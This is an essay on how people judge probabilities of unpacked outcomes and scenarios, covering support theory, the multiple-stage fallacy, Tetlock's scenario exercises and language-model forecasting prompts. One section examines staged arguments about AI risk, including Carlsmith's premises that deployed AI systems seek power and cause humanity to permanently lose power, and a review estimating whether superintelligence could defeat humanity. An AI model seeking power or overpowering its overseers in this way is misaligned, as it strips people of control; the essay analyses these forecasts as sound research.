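A forecaster can describe "death by homicide" more fully as "death by homicide, by an acquaintance or by a stranger". The two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths, but people tend to give the second a higher probability. The second description is an unpacked version of the first. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of A rather than B, when exactly one of them is true, is

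P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The support may come from data, or from a rough impression such as how easily examples come to mind. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the theory's second assumption. If an outcome A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People therefore give an outcome at least as much support when the two ways it could happen are named as when only the general outcome is named. They can give it still more when they judge each way separately and the results are added.

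Suppose catastrophe has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 19, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%. The forecaster then lists four routes to catastrophe, each with a support of 0.6. If these supports add up fully, which is the most the theory allows, catastrophe now has a support of 2.4 and a judged probability of 2.4/21.4, or about 11%. The probability rises even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the world and the word "catastrophe" already covered all four routes.

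If the forecaster also unpacks "no catastrophe" in the same proportion, into ways that crises could end peacefully or safeguards could hold, its support rises from 19 to 45.6. The probability of catastrophe is then 2.4/48, which is 5% again. The estimate rose to 11% because the forecaster had unpacked only "catastrophe". Most disaster scenarios have the same imbalance, because few writers describe in equal detail how catastrophe could be avoided.

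Checking that the two probabilities add up to 100% will not reveal the problem. According to support theory, people's estimates for an outcome and its complement add up to 100%, so the forecaster who gives catastrophe 11% will give "no catastrophe" 89%.

### What doctors and mechanics' diagrams show

*Support Theory* reports that, as predicted, unpacking the focal outcome raised its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowered it. When people judged several mutually exclusive outcomes one at a time, their estimates added up to more than 100%. The excess was smaller, but still present, when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

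Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each physician for the probability of one prognosis. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the estimates add up to 164%. The physicians can hardly have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so the cause was probably attention and not memory. Each of them gave too much weight to the prognosis on the page. (Philip Tetlock found totals above 100% among political experts, as the next section describes.)

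Half of a group of 149 medical students judged a patient's chance of surviving their hospital stay, and the other half judged the same patient's chance of dying in hospital. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% the theory predicts for a pair of outcomes. This counts against the simpler explanation that people overestimate whatever outcome they are asked about, because the two averages would then have added up to well over 100%.

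In another of these experiments, the added branches probably made the estimates more accurate. Fifty-nine junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", giving the last an average of 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and they gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Pain in that place is a classic sign of appendicitis, which the shorter list didn't name.

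People might take the naming of a possibility as a hint that it deserves attention. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that this might contribute to the effect, but noted that the Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging other prognoses. Tversky and Koehler had ruled out such hints by letting chance pick the outcome. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

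Unpacking can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same facts about a patient with fever and headache, but varied which possible causes the description mentioned. When it mentioned only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Lawyers also seem to judge a possibility more likely when researchers describe it in more detail. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found this effect in six studies of injury, custody and antitrust cases.

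Before support theory was developed, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The best known covered the reasons a car might fail to start. People hardly noticed when a tree left branches out. If the missing branches account for 40% of failures, the figure for "all other problems" should rise by 40 percentage points, but people raised it far too little. People will probably also assign too little probability to an "anything else" category at the end of a set of disaster scenarios.

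Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, while adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. Forecasters may therefore give war a higher probability if they list "war by accident" and "war by miscalculation" as separate branches than if they describe both under one heading.

### Evidence that fits every outcome

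Koehler and colleagues studied what happens when evidence fits all the possibilities equally well. They told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, and named a course the student had taken. Each participant gave a probability for each major, and only seven gave probabilities that totaled 100% or less. The totals were highest for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics. The course made each major seem more plausible when people judged that major alone, but it can't have made all four more probable, because the student had exactly one major.

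To explain this, the researchers proposed that people give less thought to the alternatives as the focal outcome gains support. In their model, the alternatives keep only a fraction w of the support they would have if someone considered each separately:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive constant. Take b as 0.2 for illustration and suppose that the various ways of avoiding catastrophe, considered separately, have a total support of 23.75. When catastrophe has a support of 1, w is 0.8, the complement has 19, and the judged probability is again 5%. If a week of writing doubles the support for catastrophe to 2, then w drops to 0.6 and the complement to 14.25. The judged probability becomes 2/16.25, or 12.3%. If the complement had stayed at 19, it would have been only 9.5%. In this model, part of the rise comes from neglecting the alternatives, much as Koehler's earlier account of explanation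 would lead one to expect.

### Examples that lower the estimate

Unpacking an outcome, or listing examples of it, does not always raise its judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that typical examples did not change people's estimates and atypical ones lowered them. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The original form of support theory can't explain the lower estimates, because it holds that a longer list never reduces support.

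Sloman and colleagues suggested that people interpret a category narrowly, based on the examples they have in mind. When asked about death from disease, most people probably think of cancer and heart disease. If the question names cirrhosis, they think of that instead of those more common causes. Naming a typical example makes no difference because people would have thought of it anyway.

In an earlier experiment from the same line of research, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States about categories such as pets. The average estimate was 56.2% when the question gave no example, 57.3% when it gave a typical one and 44.6% when it gave an atypical one. Other students memorised a list of words that included the example before they answered a question without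 it, and their estimates stayed at about 55%. The example changed estimates only when it was part of the question, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the availability heuristic.

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai also found, in four experiments with 1,115 participants, that people gave higher estimates when the examples differed from one another (*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*). One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" in the next month. A less varied version named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. They suggest that varied examples remind people of more of the category.

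A forecaster who unpacks catastrophe into "a supervolcano, a solar storm or any other catastrophe" could therefore arrive at a lower estimate. If supervolcanoes and solar storms replace war and pandemics in the forecaster's mind, and the support for catastrophe falls from 1 to 0.5, the example's 5% becomes 0.5/19.5, or 2.6%. Listing four varied and familiar routes to catastrophe would be more likely to raise the estimate.

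These findings make it doubtful that listing examples inside a single question reliably inflates the answer. There is stronger evidence that people's estimates add up to too much when they judge each possibility separately, although Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which separate estimates total less than 100% (*A note on superadditive probability judgment*). A forecaster who lists four routes and then gives one overall figure probably runs less risk of overestimating than one who estimates each route separately and adds the results.

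### Multiplying too many cautious steps

The obvious remedy for the conjunction fallacy is to multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. Earlier studies had shown that people usually judge a conjunction to be more probable than the product of their own estimates for its parts, so calculating that product should lower an inflated estimate. In the disaster story described earlier, ten steps at 80% each give a probability of about 11%. That figure can be far too low if the forecaster misjudged the steps or if the outcome does not require all of them.

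In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage multiplied out to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, named this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's three explanations for it.

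- People do not update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have already happened.
- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, or of reaching the outcome without it.
- They tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

The first problem can be very large. Suppose a project has ten steps and half of all such projects have competent teams, which complete each step with a probability of 98%. The other half have weak teams, which complete each step with a probability of 62%. Without knowing the team, a forecaster should give every step 80%. The chance of completing all ten is not 11%, though, but

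0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ = 41%

A team that has completed nine steps is almost certainly competent, so its chance of completing the tenth is about 97%. A forecaster who still gives it 80% has ignored the evidence from the first nine. The same reasoning applies to Trump's later stages, because a Trump who had survived the first three was no longer the outsider he had been in August 2015.

Forecasters who avoid extreme numbers can underestimate the probability of a scenario with many likely steps. If ten independent steps each have a true probability of 98%, all ten will happen 82% of the time. A forecaster who gives each step 80% will put the chance at 11%.

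### Two staged arguments about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known staged arguments, a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones held: the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible (65%), people have strong incentives to build it (80%), safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40%), some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways (65%), this leads to humanity permanently losing power (40%), and the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%.

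Some critics thought that the method had produced the low figure. Carlsmith agreed that there were questions to answer, but replied that when an argument isn't broken into steps, it can be hard to see how many things it requires. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also as a case for the catastrophe not happening. He also looked for catastrophes that did not need all six premises. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He doubted that such routes made up more than half of the risk, which would put the total at no more than about 10%. Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

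Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used more steps and reached a much lower figure. They were forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and entered their paper in a contest whose judges gave such AI between about 10% and 45% by 2043. Their ten steps were:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
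| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defended theirs by saying that they had kept the steps general, so that each covered many possible technologies, and had adjusted the probabilities to account for the earlier steps. Some of those adjustments lowered the product. For instance, they thought the approach of such powerful AI would make war and heavy regulation more likely. Ignoring dependence between steps therefore does not always make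 the product too low.

Their conclusion holds under some generous changes. Raising the three lowest figures to 50%, 80% and 80% gives a probability of only 4.3%. For it to exceed 10%, the geometric mean of the steps would have to rise from 58% to about 79%. But 79% would not be strange for steps that depend on one another. A world with the right algorithms, AI that learns faster than people and very low running costs would have an enormous amount of cheap skilled labour to design robots and build chip factories. Judging whether 60% for the robots and 46% for the chips are high enough in such a world requires knowledge of AI and industry that the arithmetic doesn't provide.

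### When the steps are conditional

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger gave a 90% chance that people eventually build artificial superintelligence. Disaster then required four protections to fail: ordinary training (with a 70% chance of working), better alignment methods (70%), a shutdown after an alarming near miss (60%) and AI's inability to defeat humanity (20%). This gives

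0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The blogger argued that each figure was already conditional on the earlier protections failing, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities at all. On this view, an argument deserves some scepticism simply because it has several disputed steps.

Harms agreed that reasoning in stages can be useful, but replied that calling a probability conditional does not make it so. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than people had hoped, and better methods are less likely to solve it. If that lowered their chance of success from 70% to 40%, the blogger's total would double from 2.6% to 5.2%. Harms also pointed to routes to disaster outside the five stages, such as people deliberately using an obedient superintelligence to cause terrible harm. The blogger had estimated that risk separately,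 at 8%, so the 2.6% covers only one kind of disaster.

Harms's other example shows that splitting an outcome into stages can also make a disaster look too likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year in turn. If someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that feels suitably modest, the chance of surviving the century is 37%, and the chance of disaster is 63%. An outcome tends to look improbable when a forecaster divides it into many necessary steps, so a preference for middling numbers can favour either side.

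The way a forecaster divides an argument into steps should not change its overall probability, so merging steps can expose the error. A forecaster who gives each of ten steps 80% could combine them into five pairs and judge each pair afresh. If the original estimates were right, each pair should get 64%. If the forecaster gives each pair 80% too, the overall probability rises from 11% to 33%, and at least one of the two sets of estimates comes more from a habit of answering 80% than from knowledge of the steps.

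## What happens when forecasters work with scenarios

Most people in the experiments on imagination spent a few minutes on an outcome that a researcher had chosen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' predictions over about twenty years, had some of his experts work through several possible futures in detail. He described the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants were selling such exercises to companies as a remedy for overconfidence, and Tetlock wanted to know whether they also had a drawback.

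### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The two exercises concerned the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Beforehand, the experts' probabilities for the different futures added up to about 100%. After they had thought through the scenarios for Canada, the average total was 158%, according to a 2006 post on the economics site Econlib. The experts now considered every future more likely, rather than shifting probability from one to another.

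The scenarios became more specific as the experts went on. For example, Quebec might secede, and then the Maritime provinces would stay close to Ontario while Alberta sought closer ties with the United States. Tetlock wrote that with such vivid plots in mind, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory also predicts totals above 100%, but these experts' probabilities had added up to about 100% before the exercise, so the exercise itself seems to have caused the excess.

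In a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte explains that the effect was stronger for specialists than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for well-informed professionals who were not experts on the topic. It was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

Tetlock also divided his experts into "foxes" and "hedgehogs", terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters in Tetlock's main study, but the scenario exercises raised their probability estimates more than the hedgehogs', because hedgehogs tend to dismiss stories that don't fit their theory.

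The forecaster who raised their estimate from 5% to 12% has a lot in common with the people who were most affected. Someone who spends a week writing a detailed story about a catastrophe probably knows the subject well, takes unfamiliar possibilities seriously, and is describing a large change.

When experts learned that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original figures, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox both start with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it survives. After the exercise, both put break-up at 80% and survival at 78%, a total of 158%. The hedgehog returns to 30% and 70%. The fox scales both figures down until they total 100%, which leaves the chance of a break-up at 51%, 21 points higher than before the exercise.

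It is harder to say whether the exercises made the forecasts less accurate. Econlib notes that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence for worse accuracy as limited. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so a high probability of a break-up was not obviously a mistake. The rest of Tetlock's data provides stronger evidence. His forecasters generally overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, and specialists did so more than dilettantes. An exercise that mainly raises the probability experts give to change therefore adds to an error most of them already make.

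Tetlock found that scenario exercises about past conditions partly corrected experts' tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes again made the larger error. Imagining changes to personal memories had the opposite effect in the study by De Brigard and colleagues.

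### Wider ranges and greater trust

Tetlock measured confidence as a probability. Other researchers have measured it by how much people trust a numerical forecast, or how wide a range they put around it, and their results conflict. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) compares two of these studies. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students estimated quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each estimate. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure.

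In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt even without scenarios. The students also knew more about their topics, which they had chosen themselves. A third reason may be that the two studies measured different things. In other experiments, people who received more information became surer that their prediction was right, but also thought a wider range of values was possible. A scenario could have both effects on the same person, so a researcher who measured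 only one would miss the other.

Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, compared forecasts that people made with and without scenarios. The scenarios increased confidence even when people gave their forecasts as ranges. In an earlier study, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle-of-the-road scenarios alongside past data. The participants trusted their forecasts more, but the forecasts were no more accurate.

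### Best and worst cases

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019) that scenarios could make forecasts less accurate. They asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and a promotion, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

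Goodwin and colleagues generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, those with mild scenarios by 24.3, and those with strong scenarios by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program missed it by 10.7. The students then decided how many of each product to make. Those without scenarios chose quantities that would sell 665 units on average, compared with 628 and 643 in the other two groups.

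People who read sales graphs tend to give the latest figure too much weight, and the students did this more when they had scenarios. Without scenarios, their forecasts were about 1.06 units too high for every unit by which the last week's sales exceeded the product's average. With scenarios, the error rose to about 1.52 units. The students apparently believed the best case and discounted the worst when sales had just risen, and did the reverse when sales had just fallen. Giving people opposing scenarios therefore doesn't ensure that they will weigh both.

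The scenarios did not make the students less overconfident. Each student estimated the probability that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. Even for a perfect forecast of 125, the true probability was only about 38% for the steadier products and 20% for the more variable ones. The students' answers were equivalent to about 74 to 80% for the steadier products and 68 to 76% for the more variable ones, depending on the group. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Students who had read scenarios still rated their helpfulness at more than 4 out of 5.

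The experiment was a harsh test of scenarios because a formula had produced the demand, so the scenarios could not contain any useful information. In practice, a manager who learns of a real dispute with a supplier should probably lower the forecast. The experiment does show that readers may react to a scenario even when it is uninformative, and may use it to support a pattern they already think they see.

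A second scenario can also strengthen the effect of the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who also saw an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one, in the direction it already pointed, and were more confident in those forecasts. Someone who reads a hopeful scenario next to a grim one may therefore expect worse consequences from the grim one than if they had read it alone.

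### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising on real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were planning freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. The experts included company executives, transport planners and owners of haulage firms. A few days before each workshop, the experts recommended for or against investments such as highways and rail lines and said how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert, within each type of organisation, to one of three or four scenarios.

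The experts spent the morning discussing their own scenario and judging which investments would be useful in it. In the afternoon they watched videos of all the scenarios and heard what the other groups had concluded. They answered the original questions again after each stage.

The experts' average certainty barely changed. In the first workshop, they were "highly certain" of 46% of their recommendations both before and after seeing all the scenarios. In the second, which used a finer scale, their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. But individual answers often changed, with experts revising their recommendation or their certainty in 55% of cases in the first workshop and 69% in the second. There was no control group, so some of them might have changed their answers within a few days anyway.

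In the second workshop, when experts changed their judgment of an investment after working with a single scenario, the change tended to match how their group had rated the investment in that scenario. When the group had found it useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% were against it, compared with 53% of all changes.

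The experts were supposed to judge investments for the actual next 30 years. Their scenarios were assigned at random, so receiving one was no evidence that it was more likely than the others. If an expert came to favour a port expansion only because the assigned future seemed more probable, they made the same error as the students who imagined a Carter or Ford victory. But the expert may also have discovered a use for the port that would matter in several futures. Group pressure is another possible cause, since the expert had just spent the morning with the group that gave the verdict on each investment.

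Experts were less likely to change judgments they had been completely certain of. In the second workshop, they changed 37% of these judgments after working with one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgments. Tetlock's hedgehogs similarly resisted changing their minds, though experts who were certain may have had better evidence.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios made experts prefer flexible plans. Experts chose the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% afterwards. They chose one of the more flexible options in 12% of cases before and 23% afterwards. This shift may well be an improvement if the future is uncertain, and it doesn't require accurate probabilities for any of the scenarios.

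### Training in scenarios or in probability

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock, tested whether learning to think in scenarios makes forecasts more accurate. The team competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the team randomly assigned nearly 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

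The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. It also warned against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%, two of the errors from Tetlock's earlier exercises. The probability course taught people to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

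Mellers and colleagues found that people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The table gives Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice the score from the formula given earlier.

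| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mainly in the first week, while the benefit of probability training lasted until the question closed. Perhaps thinking of more possibilities helps most when a question is new and there is little news about it.

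*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed the same year and found no difference between the two courses. Compared with no training, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. The analysis included only 384 people, who had all answered more than 30 questions and seem to have worked alone. In the data from Mellers and colleagues, the two courses gave similar results for people working alone in the first and last weeks, while probability training had a more consistent advantage in teams. The two analyses may therefore conflict mostly because they included different people.

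The tournament does not show that writing scenarios improves forecasts. People with scenario training had also practised making their probabilities add up, and nobody checked how many of them built scenarios when they answered questions. The project merged the two courses in its second year, so only one year of data covers scenario training alone.

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to label their reasoning. Forecasts that people explained by comparison with similar past events had an average Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better). Those they explained by "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" averaged 0.40, no better than forecasts with no label. But people chose their own labels, and questions with an obvious comparison may have been easier.

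The project called the best 2% of forecasters from the first year superforecasters. In the second year, they worked in elite teams and beat every other group by a wide margin. Researchers have since used them as a standard for judging both people and machines.

### Story prompts for language models

Researchers can compare forecasts made with and without a scenario much more cleanly when the forecaster is a language model, because it can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier answers. A person who is asked again remembers the probability they gave before.

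Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and gave them summaries of relevant news. One prompt asked for a probability directly, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed the question. The table shows the Brier scores, this time on the scale from 0 to 1.

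| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.305 |

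The story prompt made 11 of the 12 models less accurate, and the exception improved only slightly. On a second set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did worse with the story. The story did not simply raise the models' estimates. With it, the two Claude models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The prompt also said that the two experts were never wrong, which may have separately distorted the answers. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an ordinary scenario inflates a model's estimates.

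Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, used prompts closer to normal scenario work. They tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with 100 questions. One prompt told the model to imagine scenarios in which the event did and did not occur. Another was a "premortem", which asks the forecaster to suppose the outcome is already known and explain what led to it.

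Neither prompt changed accuracy by more than 0.01 on the Brier scale, and neither change was statistically significant in the main analysis. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain question, 44.4% with the scenario prompt and 46.9% with the premortem. Combining the prompts made no reliable difference either in a second study, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Both prompts asked for stories on each side of the question, so these results don't show what happens when a model describes only the disaster.

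Newer systems are much better forecasters than the models in these tests. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025, describes a system of that name that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had also done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A story prompt might affect such a system quite differently from the models tested here.

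### Why the results conflict

Tetlock and Schoemaker may have observed the same change in people's thinking, although they appear to disagree about whether scenarios help. In both studies, people took more possible futures seriously. This widens the range they give for a quantity such as next year's profit, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But when people assign probabilities to a list of exclusive outcomes, it pushes the total above 100%, which can't be right.

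Who writes the scenarios probably matters too. Schoemaker's students chose their own topics, so they presumably wrote their own stories, and Tetlock's experts developed theirs during the exercise. Goodwin and colleagues, like Kuhn and Sniezek, gave people finished scenarios to read. Readers can treat a finished scenario as extra information and trust the forecast more, or ignore it if it doesn't fit, but writers have to work out how each step could happen, which makes the story harder to dismiss. None of these studies compared writers with readers of the same scenarios, so this explanation is a guess.

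The number of scenarios matters less than planners have hoped. The transport experts worked with a single scenario and shifted their forecasts towards the future it described. Tetlock's experts considered several but raised the probability of all of them, and Goodwin's students had two but mostly used the one that matched the latest sales figures. Forecasters can use several scenarios to correct their estimates only if they compare them directly and, when they raise the probability of one, lower the probability of the rest.

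Finally, the transport experts were making recommendations, which, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 100%. An expert can favour both a port and a railway without contradiction. A scenario can improve such advice while distorting the probabilities behind it. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. It is worth building whether the chance of a flood is 5% or 12%, so an inflated estimate does no harm. If the barrier costs $8 million, it is worth building at 12% but not at 5%, so the decision depends on whether the forecasters found a real danger during the week they spent writing the scenario.

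## Whether catastrophe is easier to imagine than a good outcome

If imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, scenarios could raise estimates for good outcomes as much as for disasters. They would inflate estimates of catastrophe in particular only if forecasters imagine disasters more readily than the alternatives. People who assume this are claiming both that bad futures come to mind more easily than good ones and that this ease leads people to give them higher probabilities. Psychologists have tested the first claim much more thoroughly than the second.

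### Worries and hopes for a country

Psychologists use a fluency task to measure how easily people think of future events. For example, they might give people one minute to list as many things as they can that worry them about their country's future, and another minute to list things that excite them. Someone who lists six worries but only three things that excite them presumably finds worries easier to think of.

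In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018) used this task in experiments with 691 people. Participants in the United States listed more hopes than worries for their own lives, but more worries than hopes for their country. The pattern also held for the distant future and among Canadians. General pessimism can't explain it, because the same people were optimistic about their own lives.

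Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, asked 912 Americans and Britons for positive and negative events in the past and future, both for themselves and for their country. People had one minute for each list. The researchers collected the answers in spring 2020, as the first COVID-19 lockdowns began, and repeated the task with 101 people in April 2022, when most restrictions had ended. These are the average numbers of future events:

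| Whose future | Year | Positive events | Negative events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life | 2020 | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| United States | 2020 | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 1.64 | 2.86 |
| Own life | 2022 | 4.16 | 4.47 |
| Own country (mostly the UK) | 2022 | about 2.3 | about 4.2 |

People also listed more bad than good events from their country's past, but by a smaller margin. In 2022 the gap was 1.06 events for the past and 1.89 for the future. Averaged across past and future, they listed 4.16 bad and 2.69 good events.

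The pessimism about countries appeared again, but the optimism about people's own lives did not. Yamashiro and colleagues suspected that the pandemic had removed it, but they couldn't check because they had no matching lists from before 2020.

Showing people a few cheerful examples does not seem to remove the pessimism. Peña and Rajaram's *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking* reports four experiments in which American students had five minutes to list worries for their country and five minutes to list hopes. Students who first read neutral examples, such as archaeologists finding an old gold coin, listed an average of 5.60 worries and 3.88 hopes. In later experiments, some students read positive or negative examples instead, and the gap stayed about the same. But the students read for only two minutes, and a fully developed hopeful scenario that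 takes a week to write might do more.

Working in a group may make the imbalance worse. *Collective Future Thinking*, a conference poster by Li and Szpunar (2020), reported that people came up with more worries about their country's future when they discussed it with others. Many organisations write their scenarios in workshops, so it would be useful to know how large this effect is and whether people also come up with more hopes.

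### Where the pessimism disappears

Researchers find less consistent pessimism when they ask for future events in general rather than for separate lists of good and bad ones. Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025), in *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, asked 862 Americans and 686 people in mainland China to list events they imagined in their nation's future, then rate how positive and how negative each one was. On average, about half of the events on the Americans' lists were more positive than negative, compared with about 90% on the Chinese lists. With the two countries combined, people aged 60 or over had slightly more positive lists (71%) than people aged 20 to 39 (66%).

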